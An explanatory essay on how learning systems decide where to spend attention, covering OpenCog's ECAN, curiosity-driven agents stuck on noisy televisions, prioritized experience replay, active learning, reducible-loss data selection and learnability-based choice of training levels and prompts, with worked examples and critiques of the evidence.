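PLN chose its starting points by tournament selection, which draws several Atoms and keeps the one with the highest STI. When it reached a surprising conclusion, the system raised that conclusion's STI, and ECAN spread the increase to related Atoms. Goertzel and colleagues defined surprise by comparing a statement's truth value with the truth value typical of its category. "Bob smokes" is surprising if Bob is much more likely to smoke than the average person the system knows about. If J is the Jensen–Shannon divergence,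 a measure of the difference between two probability distributions, the surprise score is

J × 10^J.

Goertzel and colleagues chose this formula as a simple way to exaggerate the gap between low and high divergences. A divergence of 0.5 scores about 12.6 times as much as a divergence of 0.1. They report that the formula seems to work well in practice, but still want one with a better theoretical basis.

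In each cycle, PLN took five inference steps and ECAN ran once. The test measured how many cycles it took, averaged over 100 runs, to reach the correct conclusions about Anna, Bob, Edward and Frank. Above a very low level of noise, this average stayed within about the same range as M grew. Without ECAN, PLN failed to find the correct conclusions once there was appreciable noise, though it would have found them eventually, after a huge amount of time.

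This is the best evidence in ECAN's favour, but the experiment only compared PLN with and without ECAN's guidance. Goertzel and colleagues did not compare ECAN with a simple ranking, such as choosing the most surprising or most recently used Atoms, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the currency, rent and links from the effect of the surprise score.

The surprise score may account for much of the result, because the test suits it unusually well. All the added people had the same truth values. As M grows, they make up more of the average against which the system measures surprise, so conclusions about them become less surprising and the original four people stand out. Irrelevant facts in a real database would vary, and many of them would be surprising. Goertzel and colleagues also describe the problem as a toy one, which they picked because they expected ECAN to do well on it.

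Goertzel and colleagues also had to change ECAN to get these results. Previously, the focus included every Atom with an STI above a fixed threshold. They report that the focus sometimes grew too large during the experiment and noise heavily polluted the reasoning, so irrelevant Atoms were getting attention under ECAN's own scores. They limited the focus to the top 30 Atoms, a measure they call somewhat crude. The cap reduces how many irrelevant Atoms can enter, but the scores still determine which 30 Atoms are included.

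They also changed the rent so that it roughly balanced wages in every cycle. Earlier, rent and wages had drifted apart until the bank's reserves were far from their starting level, which made the system behave erratically. Something similar happened in the Hayek machine when money entered or left too quickly.

### Two other ways to assign attention

Pei Wang's reasoning system NARS has the same shortage of time but doesn't use a currency to manage it. Temple University's *A General Theory of Intelligence* describes how NARS groups its knowledge by concept. The statements "a robin is a bird" and "a bird is an animal" both belong to the concept "bird". Both premises of an inference must come from the same concept, so NARS has to select "bird" before it can conclude that a robin is an animal. If NARS neglects a concept, it can't make any of the inferences that depend on it.

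NARS gives each concept and task a budget of three values. Priority determines how likely the system is to process the item now, and durability determines how slowly that priority fades. Quality is a longer-term estimate of the item's worth, and it keeps the priority of a valuable item from fading too far. Priority works much like STI, while quality is a little closer to LTI. ECAN has no equivalent of durability, so two Atoms with the same STI lose the same amount of it to rent, even if one concerns a passing event and the other a problem that will take hours.

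NARS stores its items in "bags", which Temple University's *Memory and Control* describes as probabilistic priority queues. The system draws items at random but favours those with high priority. It still draws low-priority items occasionally, so it can correct a priority that was set too low. The three values are still proxies, though, and an item that is often easy to use can keep a high priority without helping with the task that matters.

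In his doctoral thesis, Helgi Pall Helgason argues that any system with general intelligence needs attention, because every real task has a time limit. He criticizes most AI architectures for being built as if they will have all the computing power they need. His own design forms patterns from the system's current goals and predictions, then prioritizes incoming data that match them. A separate process picks out unexpected data.

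This has an advantage over a score based on past use. If the goal is to find out whether Anna is ill, a new report about her health can get attention immediately, even though no part of the system has used it. But data can match a pattern without helping to reach the goal, and a useful fact may match no pattern because the system hadn't predicted that it would be needed. ECAN can sometimes find such a fact through its links, so the two approaches tend to miss different things.

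### ECAN in Hyperon

OpenCog's developers have since rebuilt most of the system from scratch as Hyperon, as Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues (2023) explain in *OpenCog Hyperon*. The Hyperon forum lists ECAN among the new project's components, as an attention and resource allocation system meant to encourage different forms of reasoning to work together.

iCog Labs is rewriting ECAN in MeTTa, Hyperon's programming language. The public code includes tests of individual parts, such as the one that creates Hebbian links, and a script for an experiment with data from WordNet and ConceptNet, two large databases of words and everyday concepts. These should provide far more varied distractions than the identical strangers of 2016. The project's introduction explains how to run the experiment but gives no results.

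Goertzel's *Wild Times in the AGI Lab* also presents OmegaClaw, a conversational agent that uses Hyperon's store of Atoms as both its long-term and its working memory. A program can use that store without using ECAN to rank its contents, so a good conversation with OmegaClaw would not by itself be evidence for ECAN. A direct test would compare ECAN with a plain ranking by recent use in the same agent, with the same memory and the same number of reasoning steps.

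## Why do curious agents get stuck on noise?

OpenCog's 2016 experiment gave extra importance to surprising conclusions. Curious agents in reinforcement learning depend on surprise much more heavily. Such an agent predicts what it will observe after each action and receives a reward when the prediction is wrong. Its designer wants it to spend time where it can learn the most, and uses prediction error as a proxy for that. Researchers call this reward intrinsic because the agent generates it, whereas an extrinsic reward, such as points in a game, comes from the task.

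The proxy often works. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents on prediction error alone, without the score or an end-of-game signal, in 54 simulated environments, including 48 Atari games. One version of the agent still outscored random play in 75% of the Atari games. In Breakout, each brick the ball destroys makes the remaining pattern more complicated and harder to predict, while losing brings back a wall the agent has seen many times. Burda and colleagues think the agents succeeded partly because game designers use novelty to guide players through the task.

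### Reducible error and noise

Let *y* be the next observation, *ŷ* the agent's prediction, and *m* the average of *y* given everything the agent can observe. The expected squared error has two parts:

E[(*y* − *ŷ*)²] = (*m* − *ŷ*)² + E[(*y* − *m*)²]

The agent can reduce the first part by learning to predict *m*, but the second part is noise that no amount of practice will reduce. The agent observes only the total.

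Suppose (with invented numbers) that a robot can pull a lever or watch a television screen. The lever produces a number by a fixed rule, and the robot's squared error in predicting it starts at 9. The screen shows random numbers with an average of 0 and a variance of 4. The robot at first predicts 1 for the screen, so its expected squared error is (0 − 1)² + 4 = 5. Each time the robot tries an option, it removes 20% of the reducible error for that option.

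| Times tried | Expected error, lever | Expected error, screen |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.00 | 5.00 |
| 1 | 7.20 | 4.80 |
| 5 | 2.95 | 4.33 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 4.11 |
| 20 | 0.10 | 4.01 |

A robot that always chooses the option with the larger expected error starts by pulling the lever three times. It then looks at the screen three times and pulls the lever once more, which lowers the lever's error to 3.69, or 41% of its initial value. After that it watches the screen forever, because the screen's error never falls below 4. Adding more levers would only delay this, since the robot would abandon each one at about the same point. If someone made it master every lever, only the screen would still earn it a reward.

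This trap resembles what Manheim and Garrabrant call a change in regime, though Burda and colleagues do not mention Goodhart's law. The agent's largest prediction errors come from inexperience at first and from noise later.

An agent can also get stuck where nothing is random. *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development* (Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner, 2007) describes a robot that seeks unpredictable results and so keeps running fast into a wall. The bounce obeys the laws of mechanics, but the robot can't measure its own body and the wall precisely enough to predict it. An agent can get stuck in the same way if its model is too simple. *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents* (Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues, 2021) therefore separates the error that more data would remove from the bias that remains because the model can't fit the facts.

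### The television in the maze

Burda and colleagues saw no such trap in their games, so they built one in a 3D maze with nine rooms. The agent could move forwards, turn left or right by 15 degrees, or do nothing. It started in the room farthest from the goal and received an extrinsic reward of 1 for reaching the goal. Agents trained on this reward alone never found the goal, but those that also received a curiosity reward typically learned to reach it every time.

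Then Burda and colleagues put a television in the maze and gave the agent an extra action that changed the channel at random. They summarised each image before prediction using either a fixed, untrained network or inverse dynamics features, which a network learns by working out which action led from one image to the next. These features tend to leave out whatever the agent can't influence, but that doesn't help when the agent's own action changes the channel.

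With both kinds of features, the television slowed learning drastically, though some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently if the run was long enough. The published learning curves normally average only three runs, which is enough to show the slowdown but not to measure its size.

Ordinary games can contain the same trap. In Bank Heist, the player drives a getaway car through mazes and robs banks, which move to random places whenever the car leaves a maze and returns. Mavor-Parker and colleagues found that an agent using inverse dynamics features repeatedly left and re-entered the maze, dropping dynamite as it went. It could not predict where the banks would appear or when the dynamite would explode. Its game score rose because banks sometimes appeared on top of the car, but the area it covered fell sharply, so the score was a misleading measure of its exploration.

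### Predicting a fixed network instead

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, removed the randomness from the prediction problem. In random network distillation (RND), a target network with fixed, random weights turns each observation into a list of numbers. A second network, the predictor, learns to produce the same list from the observations the agent has collected. The reward is the predictor's error, which tends to be high for observations unlike those it has trained on.

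In the example, the predictor only has to reproduce the target's output for the number that has already appeared, not guess which number the screen will show next. Almost all of these numbers lie between −6 and 6, so the predictor soon learns the target's outputs over that range and the reward disappears.

Burda and colleagues list four causes of prediction error: too little data, randomness in what is being predicted, an inadequate model, and training that fails to find the best fit. The designer wants the agent to respond only to the lack of data. Random network distillation (RND) removes the randomness, because its target network always gives the same output for the same observation. It also avoids the inadequate model, because the designer can choose a target that the predictor is able to copy, but training can still fail to find the best fit.

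The difference was large in Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which players must cross many dangerous rooms to find rewards. Burda and colleagues kept the rest of their method, RND, but made the network predict features of the next observation. This agent averaged 400 points, against 8,152 for RND and 2,497 for an agent with no curiosity reward. It ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. The game sometimes repeated the previous action at random, so the agent could not predict at a doorway whether one more step would take it through. In another game, Venture, the two curious agents scored about the same (1,712 and 1,859), so the harm depends on whether the game contains such a trap.

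RND still uses novelty as a proxy for importance. Once the agent had collected the points it could get reliably, it often kept jumping back and forth over a moving skull. Burda and colleagues suggest that such dangerous moments are rare in the agent's experience, which would keep the predictor's error high. RND also gives too little reward for long-term plans. To finish the first level, the agent has to leave easier doors shut and save two of its four keys for the final doors, which it rarely did.

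RND also gets stuck on a television that shows enough different pictures. Mavor-Parker and colleagues added an action to Super Mario Bros. and Space Invaders that replaced the next frame with an image from CIFAR-10, a large set of small photographs. RND did well without this television but got stuck with it, apparently because there were too many pictures for the predictor to have learned them all yet.

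*Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) addresses a different weakness of RND, whose reward can be inconsistent. It draws the target's outputs from a normal distribution, which allows an analysis of how the reward shrinks. The analysis assumes that the distributions for different states are independent, although a neural network tends to give similar states similar distributions.

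### Rewarding progress

Mavor-Parker and colleagues credit Jürgen Schmidhuber with the original prediction-error reward and the first remedy for its problem with noise, both published in 1991. The remedy rewards learning progress, the rate at which prediction error falls with practice.

In the example, the tenth pull lowers the lever's error by 0.24, while the first look at the screen lowers the screen's error by 0.20. A robot that chose the greatest progress would therefore pull the lever ten times before looking at the screen. After that, it would alternate between them while the gains from both shrank towards zero. A second, untried lever would immediately offer more progress than either.

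Early systems compared the robot's average error now with its average error shortly before, even if it had changed activities in between. Oudeyer and colleagues point out that such a robot can earn a reward just by switching activities. If it turns from the screen, with an error near 4, to a lever it has mastered, with an error near 0, its error falls by about 4 although it has learned nothing. Their system, Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity, compares errors only between similar situations. When they tried it on a physical robot on a baby's play mat, the robot first spent its time on what was easy to learn, then gradually moved on to harder activities, and avoided those in which it could learn nothing.

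Three other problems follow from the definition of learning progress, and the lever and screen can illustrate them.

Estimating progress takes many observations. Suppose the screen's numbers are normally distributed and the robot subtracts its average error over the last 100 looks from its average over the 100 before. By chance alone, this difference has a standard deviation of 0.8, more than three times the real gain from the lever's tenth pull. As in any ranking by noisy scores, the screen will often rank first by luck. Cutting the standard deviation to 0.1 would take 6,400 looks in each period, which is far too long to detect learning on the lever, since the robot can learn almost everything about it in 20 pulls.

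Relearning something forgotten can look like new progress. A neural network that trains on something else may lose what it learned about the lever, so its error climbs from 0.10 back to 9. When the robot returns to the lever, it can earn the same 8.90 of progress again. If the system counts the rise in error as negative progress, the loss and the gain cancel out. If it ignores rises, or has already discarded its record of the old error, the robot can repeat the cycle indefinitely. Relearning is worthwhile if the robot needs the skill, but the robot earns the reward either way.

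Some tasks are also too hard to show early progress. A robot might try a combination lock 200 times without improving, then find it easy once it has the first digit. Until then its progress is zero, the same as at a screen it has watched for a long time, so a robot rewarded for progress would leave both, while one rewarded for prediction error would stay at the lock.

### Estimating the noise and subtracting it

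Mavor-Parker and colleagues keep the prediction error but subtract an estimate of the noise. Their network has two outputs for each next observation: a predicted value and a predicted variance. For a single number, the reward is

(*y* − *ŷ*)² − η × predicted variance,

where η is a weight that the designer sets. With η = 1 and accurate variances, a robot that has learned the screen's average earns 4 − 4 = 0 there, while the untried lever still earns 9 − 0 = 9.

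However, the network has to learn the variance from its own errors. If the average squared error for an option is *e*, the standard training loss is lowest when the predicted variance is also *e*, whatever caused the error. So if the network learns to predict the variance faster than the outcome, it will treat the lever's initial error of 9 as noise, and the robot will get no reward for pulling it. Mavor-Parker and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee the method subtracts only noise, and that variance estimates may be unreliable in unfamiliar places, which is where a curious agent should go.

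In grid worlds with four or six rooms, one action scrambled about half of the next observation. This made an ordinary curious agent visit far fewer states, but barely affected the agent that subtracted noise. In Super Mario Bros. and Space Invaders, the noise-subtracting agent beat RND when the television was present, but lost to RND when it was absent. In Bank Heist, the noise-subtracting agent covered more of the maze but scored poorly.

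### Learning-progress monitoring

A system can measure progress directly by keeping an old copy of its model and comparing the old and new errors. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, replace the old copy with a second network that predicts how large its error would have been. The reward in their method, Learning Progress Monitoring (LPM), is

predicted log error of the previous model − log error of the current model.

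Using an average from the second network makes the reward less erratic than comparing two single errors. The logarithm makes the reward depend on the proportion by which the error falls. In the example, every pull of the lever earns −ln(0.8) = 0.22, whether the error falls from 9 to 7.2 or from 0.10 to 0.08. The first look at the screen earns 0.04, and later looks soon earn almost nothing. Rewarding proportional improvement keeps the noise from dominating, but it also lets the robot keep earning rewards for improvements too small to matter.

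Hou and colleagues prove that a simplified version of the reward is at least a constant times the information gain, which measures how much the data change the model's beliefs about its parameters. Under a further condition, the reward is zero exactly when the gain is zero. The inequality allows a large reward for a small gain, so it does not establish that the reward is a "monotone indicator" of information gain, as they describe it.

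In a test with images of handwritten digits, some digits always led to the same next image and others to a random one. LPM's rewards for both fell to zero after about 150 training steps, compared with about 400 for the noise-subtracting method. Hou and colleagues also used a 3D maze with 2,176 places to visit. LPM visited more places than the other methods when one wall showed random pixels (1,434) and when the idle action brought up a random picture (1,340). Without noise, a method that rewards distance from what the agent has already seen did slightly better than LPM.

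The drawback of resisting noise was clearer in MountainCar, a simulation of a car in a valley. Without noise, LPM covered 76.5% of the possible states, while an ensemble method, which rewards disagreement between several models, covered 91.2%. When one action could replace the observation with random numbers, LPM covered 67.0% and the ensemble 61.0%. That 6-point lead is uncertain because each method had only five runs and LPM's standard deviation was 14.6 points. LPM's much smaller drop is better evidence that it resists noise. LPM also had the best score in four of six Atari tests. The method that scored highest on the original Space Invaders lost its entire score when Hou and colleagues added noise.

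### Telogenesis

None of these rewards tells an agent to go back to something just because it hasn't looked there for a long time. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Telogenesis*, add this to a score for choosing which variables to observe:

priority = *w*₁ × ignorance + *w*₂ × surprise + *w*₃ × (1 − e^(−λΔ*t*))

Ignorance is the agent's uncertainty about the variable, and surprise is its last prediction error divided by its estimated standard deviation. Staleness grows with the time Δ*t* since the agent last observed the variable. The weights *w* set how much each term counts, and λ sets how fast staleness grows. The agent chooses a variable at random but favours those with high priority.

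Deng and colleagues tested this in two simulated systems. The smaller one had 6 variables, 3 of which changed every 15 time steps, and the agent could observe one variable per step. The larger one had 16 variables in four linked groups, and the agent could observe two per step. Deng and colleagues compared priority with observing the variables in a fixed rotation, choosing at random, and choosing the variable with the largest last error. They first measured average error over all variables, including those the agent was not observing. In further simulations with up to 48 variables and one observation per step, they measured how long after a change the agent first observed any affected variable.

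| Method | Error, 6 variables | Error, 16 variables | Delay in steps, 48 variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priority | 0.147 | 0.236 | 4.03 |
| Rotation | 0.132 | 0.236 | 7.66 |
| Random | 0.152 | 0.267 | 4.11 |
| Largest last error | 0.134 | 0.381 | not reported |

The ranking depends on the metric. Rotation beat priority on average error in the smaller system and tied with it in the larger one, but it was much slower to reach a changed variable. Deng and colleagues present this reversal as their main finding. They argue that delay is the fairer test, because an agent can't know its error on variables it hasn't observed. But the choice of test depends on the designer's goal, and someone who needs an accurate picture of the whole system should still care about average error.

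Their explanation for the shorter delay is weaker. They say that surprise and staleness direct the agent towards variables that have probably changed, but random choice was just as fast. With 24 variables, priority and random choice both took 4.10 steps, and with 32, random choice was slightly faster (3.98 steps against 4.23). Priority's lead over rotation grows because rotation gets slower as the number of variables increases. The measure also counts observing a changed variable as a success even if the agent doesn't notice the change.

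In the larger system, the method that picks the variable with the largest last error kept choosing the same few variables and never measured its error on the others. This selective measurement shows why staleness can help.

Deng and colleagues say their ablations, which test partial versions of the score, show that all three terms are necessary. They tested ignorance alone, then added surprise, then staleness. In the smaller system, the full score had an error of 0.147, compared with 0.148 for ignorance alone. They did not test a version without ignorance, so the ablations can't show that ignorance is needed. An agent that always observed the stalest variable would rotate through all of them, and rotation did at least as well as the full score on average error.

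In a third experiment, Deng and colleagues gave each variable its own λ, which rose when observations of that variable were surprising. Half the variables had a 15% chance of changing at each step, and the other half had a 2% chance. After 200 steps, λ averaged 0.289 for the 15% group and 0.202 for the 2% group, so the agent had learned from its observations which variables changed more often.

*Telogenesis* is a single preprint, and its agents start with the right kind of model for their simulated worlds. It also reports no test with a variable that is pure noise. Such a variable would keep producing surprises, raising both its surprise term and its λ, so the agent might return to it more and more often, as it would to a noisy television.

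## What goes wrong when a learner picks its own training examples?

A curious agent chooses what to observe next. Many learning systems also choose which of the examples they already have to train on, because spending equal time on each would waste much of it on examples they learn nothing from. Here, too, a common proxy is how badly the system did on an example last time.

### Replaying the largest errors

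Reinforcement learning agents often store past transitions, each consisting of a situation, an action, the reward that followed and the next situation. DQN, which reached human level on many Atari games, kept its last million transitions and trained on random draws from them, using each about eight times. Schaul, Quan and colleagues (2015), in *Prioritized Experience Replay*, made the draw favour transitions with large errors. In simplified form, the error is

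δ = reward + γ × V(next situation) − V(this situation),

where V is the agent's estimate of future reward and γ, usually just below 1, discounts rewards that come later. Schaul and colleagues say that the ideal measure would be how much the agent can learn from a transition in its current state. They use the size of δ as a proxy because the agent computes it anyway.

The order in which a learner replays stored transitions can greatly affect how fast it learns. Schaul and colleagues built a test with a row of *n* situations, where a wrong action in any of them ends the attempt and the only reward is at the far end. Random actions reach the reward with probability 2^(−*n*), so almost every stored transition comes from a failure. With an oracle that always picked the most useful transition to replay, the system learned exponentially faster than with random replay. Always replaying the transition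 with the largest error was also much faster than random replay, and it needs no oracle.

But the stored errors become outdated, because the agent measures its own memory selectively. It updates an error only when it replays that transition, since rechecking the whole memory would take too much computation. For example, an agent might explore a corridor with a prize at the end. It first steps from A to B when it values both places at zero, so the error is zero. Later it finds the prize, and its estimate for B rises to 0.9. It could now learn something from the step from A to B, but the stored error is still zero, and the transition may drop out of memory before the agent replays it.

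Schaul and colleagues therefore draw transitions at random with probability

P(*i*) = *p*ᵢ^α / Σₖ *p*ₖ^α, where *p*ᵢ = |δᵢ| + ε.

The small constant ε gives every transition some chance of replay. With α = 0 all transitions are equally likely, and a larger α favours large errors more strongly. A second version sets *p*ᵢ to 1 divided by the transition's rank, so one very large error can't dominate the sampling. Schaul and colleagues also suggest a bonus for transitions that haven't been replayed for a long time, similar to the staleness term in *Telogenesis*.

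Noisy rewards cause a different problem. Suppose the last move of a game earns a reward of 10 one time in ten and nothing otherwise. Its true value is 1, and the agent has learned this value. The error is still 9 when the move is rewarded and 1 when it isn't. With α = 1 and ε close to zero, the rewarded cases make up half of the replays of this move, since 0.1 × 9 equals 0.9 × 1. They raise the estimate until it settles at 2.5.

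To correct this bias, Schaul and colleagues multiply each update by

*w*ᵢ = (1 / (*N* × P(*i*)))^β,

where *N* is the number of stored transitions. This is a form of inverse-probability weighting. With β = 1 it fully compensates for the uneven draw, and the estimate in the example returns to 1. They raise β to 1 only gradually, because they expect the bias to matter most near the end of training. They also divide all the weights by the largest one, so the correction can only make an update smaller.

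The correction fixes the agent's value estimate but doesn't change which transitions it replays most. Even when the agent values the last move correctly, its error on that move averages 1.8, while its error on a predictable transition it has learned is zero. So it keeps replaying the noisy move, taking smaller steps each time. Schaul and colleagues acknowledge that the size of the error is a problematic proxy when some transitions are unlearnable. They tried ranking transitions by the change in error since the last replay, which is closer to learning progress, but this did no better in preliminary tests. They suggest this may be because their games were nearly deterministic.

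In those games, the method beat random replay in 41 of 49 and raised the median score from 48% to 106%, where 0% is random play and 100% is a human player. When added to a stronger system, Double DQN, it raised the median from 111% to 128% and roughly doubled the speed of learning. The agents clipped rewards and errors to between −1 and 1, which removed the worst spikes, so we can't learn much from these results about how well the method handles heavy noise. *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the same formulas to language models.

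### Asking for labels where the model is unsure

An active learner has a pool of unlabelled examples and asks people to label the ones it expects to be most useful. It can't rank them by error, because it doesn't know the right answers, so it often ranks them by uncertainty. Two common scores are

least confidence = 1 − (the highest probability the model gives to any answer)

entropy = −Σ *p*(*y*) ln *p*(*y*), summed over the possible answers *y*.

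Both scores can be high either because the model has more to learn or because the question has no single answer. For example, a photo might show four objects on a shelf, with the question "What is on the shelf?" If people are equally likely to name any of the four, a perfectly trained model gives each a probability of 0.25, so its least-confidence score stays at 0.75 and its entropy at 1.39. If the model hasn't yet learned which of two answers to another question is correct, and gives each a probability of 0.5, the scores are only 0.5 and 0.69. The active learner therefore selects the shelf question first.

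Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues (2021), in *Mind Your Outliers!*, tested eight active learning methods on questions about images, using five models and four datasets that ranged from about 4,000 to more than 900,000 training examples. The models started with labels for 5% to 50% of the pool. None of the methods consistently beat random selection, and some did worse, though one did slightly better with one model on a small set of questions about sport. Some of the methods look for disagreement between several versions of a model and others look for variety, so the problem was not limited to methods that rely on uncertainty alone.

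To find out why, Karamcheti and colleagues trained a model on the full data and recorded how much probability it gave to each correct answer during training. For 25–30% of the examples, this probability was low and hardly changed. They inspected 100 such examples from each of the two largest datasets, and all 200 belonged to a few recognisable groups, which they call collective outliers. These were questions that required reading text in the image or knowing facts from outside it in one dataset, and questions that were underspecified or needed several steps of reasoning in the other. The active learners selected such examples early and turned to easier ones only when the outliers began to run out.

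When Karamcheti and colleagues removed half of the pool, mostly outliers, active learning needed only a third to a half as many labels as random selection. Removing 25% or 10% helped less. This supports their explanation, but it isn't a clean test, because outliers made up at most 30% of the examples, so at least two-fifths of what they removed must have been something else. They also needed all the labels to identify the outliers, whereas active learning is meant to reduce labelling. They present the removal only as a way to analyse the failure.

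Whether an example is an outlier also depends on the model. A system that can read text could learn from a question about the words on a sign, and people who use image-description apps may need the answer. Removing such questions reduces the number of labels needed but leaves the system less able to answer them.

### Subtracting the loss that training can't remove

When labels are already available, a learner can compare its own error with that of a second model. Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022), in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable*, start from the question that the score should answer: which example, if the model trained on it now, would most reduce its loss on data that it hasn't seen? Training on every candidate to find out would be far too expensive. Using Bayes' rule, they turn the question into a comparison of two losses on the candidate itself, and then approximate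 it by

reducible holdout loss = L[*y* | *x*; D_t] − L[*y* | *x*; D_ho].

L is the loss, −ln of the probability a model gives to the label *y* of example *x*. The first term comes from the model in training, which has seen the data D_t. The second comes from another model trained only on a separate holdout set, D_ho, and estimates how much loss would remain after learning from plenty of similar data.

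For example, consider three photos of clothes, with invented probabilities:

| Photo | Probability of the label, current model | Probability of the label, holdout model | Current loss | Holdout loss | Reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A coat mislabelled as a dress | 0.02 | 0.025 | 3.91 | 3.69 | 0.22 |
| An ordinary T-shirt | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.05 | −0.03 |
| A shawl in an unfamiliar style | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.61 | 0.22 | 1.39 |

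A learner that ranked examples by current loss would train on the mislabelled coat first. Ranking by reducible loss puts the shawl first, because the holdout model can predict its label. Both models have a high loss on the coat, so subtracting one loss from the other leaves little.

In practice, the system draws a large batch at random, computes the score for every item, and trains on the top tenth. Mindermann and colleagues compared this with random selection and with choosing the highest current loss. In some tests they gave 10% of the examples a random label. The final accuracies were:

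| Dataset | Random | Highest loss | Reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 87% | 90% | 91% |
| CIFAR-10, noisy labels | 85% | 28% | 91% |
| CIFAR-100 | 54% | 42% | 61% |
| CIFAR-100, noisy labels | 50% | 4% | 60% |
| Clothing-1M | 70% | 65% | 72% |

In the first two rows, choosing the examples with the highest loss beat random selection when the labels were clean, but its performance fell sharply when a tenth of the labels were wrong. In tests with noisy labels, this method picked far more corrupted examples than random selection did.

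Clothing-1M contains over a million photos from the web, many with wrong labels. On this dataset, selection by reducible loss reached the same accuracy as random selection in 18 times fewer training steps, averaged over several kinds of network. The saving in computation was much smaller, at 2.7 times fewer operations with one of the networks, including those used to train the holdout model. Each step trains on one item in ten but has to compute the loss on all ten, and Mindermann and colleagues estimate that this scoring can take about three times as much computation as the training itself. Extra machines can do the scoring in parallel, so the method suits developers who need to save time more than hardware.

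The holdout model can be small and fairly inaccurate. On Clothing-1M, a single holdout model with only 62% accuracy was used for all the networks. However, each shortcut changes which examples the system selects. In a test on handwritten digits, the final score had a rank correlation of 0.51 with the closest feasible version of the ideal score. The final score still worked well in training. But a small holdout model may fail on a valid example that the larger model could have learned, and that example then gets a low score, as if its label were wrong.

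The learner can also neglect rare material. If the holdout set contains few photos of shawls, the holdout model will predict them badly, and their loss will look irreducible. Mindermann and colleagues intend this when such examples are also rare in use, because learning them does little for average accuracy. They warn that the effect on data about minority groups needs study. Selection could favor or neglect these groups, since a model also learns common groups sooner and then has less reducible loss on them. A designer who wants all groups to matter could represent them equally in the holdout set. *Prioritizing Samples in Reinforcement Learning with Reducible Loss* (2022) proposes using reducible loss to prioritize samples in experience replay.

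### Training levels that are neither too easy nor too hard

Some agents train in simulated levels, such as mazes, that a program can generate in unlimited numbers. A popular way to choose among them is by regret, the difference between the best possible return on a level and the agent's own. Regret is zero on a level that nobody can solve, which makes it a better guide than difficulty. But computing it requires the best policy for every level, so practical systems estimate it. Two common estimates, for a level that takes *T* steps, are

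MaxMC = (1/*T*) Σₜ (R_max − V(*o*ₜ))

PVL = (1/*T*) Σₜ max(Σ_{*k* ≥ *t*} (γλ)^(*k* − *t*) δₖ, 0).

R_max is the highest return the agent has ever achieved on the level, and V(*o*ₜ) is the return it expects given its observation at step *t*. PVL (positive value loss) uses the same error δ as prioritised replay but counts only cases that went better than expected. λ controls the weight given to later errors.

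In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) tested what these estimates correlate with, using a simulated robot that finds its way to a goal with a laser range sensor. They compared the scores of 2,500 levels, spread evenly from those the robot never solved to those it always solved. MaxMC didn't correlate with how learnable a level was, and correlated slightly and positively with the success rate. PVL correlated weakly with learnability, but varied so much that it also gave high scores to many levels the robot had already mastered. They think the cause is poor value estimates, because the robot sees too little of the level to judge its chances.

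A simple case shows how this could happen. Suppose solving a level earns 1 and failing earns 0, with no discounting, and the agent can't tell three solvable levels apart, so it expects 0.6 on each:

| Level | Success rate *p* | True regret | MaxMC | *p*(1 − *p*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never solved so far | 0 | 1 | −0.6 | 0 |
| Solved half the time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.25 |
| Always solved | 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |

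MaxMC ranks the mastered level as high as the half-mastered one. It ranks the level with the most regret last because the agent has never achieved the best return possible on that level.

Rutherford and colleagues replace the estimate with *p*(1 − *p*). The first factor is the chance that the agent succeeds, which gives it something to learn from, and the second is how much it could still improve. Their method, Sampling For Learnability, typically tries the agent on 5,000 random levels and keeps the 1,000 with the highest scores. For the next 50 updates, half of the training levels come from this set and half are random. Then it measures again so that the scores don't become too stale.

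In one test, the researchers ran each trained agent ten times on 10,000 random solvable levels and picked out the levels where it did worst. They then reran the agent on those levels before reporting a result, because it would have done badly on some of them only by chance. The new method did better than the existing ones on the worst levels, though in the single-robot test all methods did about equally well on average across all levels.

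They also tested an oracle that drew only solvable levels and ranked them by 1 − *p*, which comes close to true regret on such levels. It performed about as well as *p*(1 − *p*). When unsolvable levels were included, the same score did badly because it ranked them highest. So regret itself may be a good measure of what to train on, and the failure comes from the estimates of it.

The replacement also has limits. Playing thousands of levels to score them takes time, although in these fast simulators it took much less than the training. Rutherford and colleagues also restrict the score to deterministic tasks with two outcomes. If a fair coin toss decided the outcome of a level, *p* would stay at 0.5 and the score would stay at its maximum, so the agent would keep returning to that level, as it would to a noisy television, even though practice couldn't improve its results.

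### Choosing prompts for language models

Developers now use nearly the same score to choose prompts when they train language models by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. In one widely used method, GRPO, the model writes a group of *G* answers to each prompt, and each answer earns 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. The training signal for answer *i* is its advantage over the group:

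*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − average reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards + a small constant)

If all the answers are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the rewards. *ThinkPrior* (2026) calls these silent groups. With success rate *p*, the chance of a group that isn't silent is

U(*p*) = 1 − *p*^*G* − (1 − *p*)^*G*.

For two answers, U equals 2*p*(1 − *p*), so it ranks prompts in the same order as Rutherford and colleagues' score. Larger groups make the curve flatter. With eight answers, U is 0.992 at *p* = 0.5, 0.83 at *p* = 0.2 and 0.337 at *p* = 0.05 or 0.95. By this measure, avoiding the extremes matters much more than hitting 0.5 precisely.

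*Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2025) accordingly keeps prompts in a middle band of success rates. *LearnAlign* (2025) uses *p*(1 − *p*) directly and describes it as the only smooth, symmetric function that has a single peak at intermediate difficulty, is zero at *p* = 1 and fits measures based on Fisher information. U has the same shape and is also zero at both ends, so only the Fisher information condition could single out *p*(1 − *p*).

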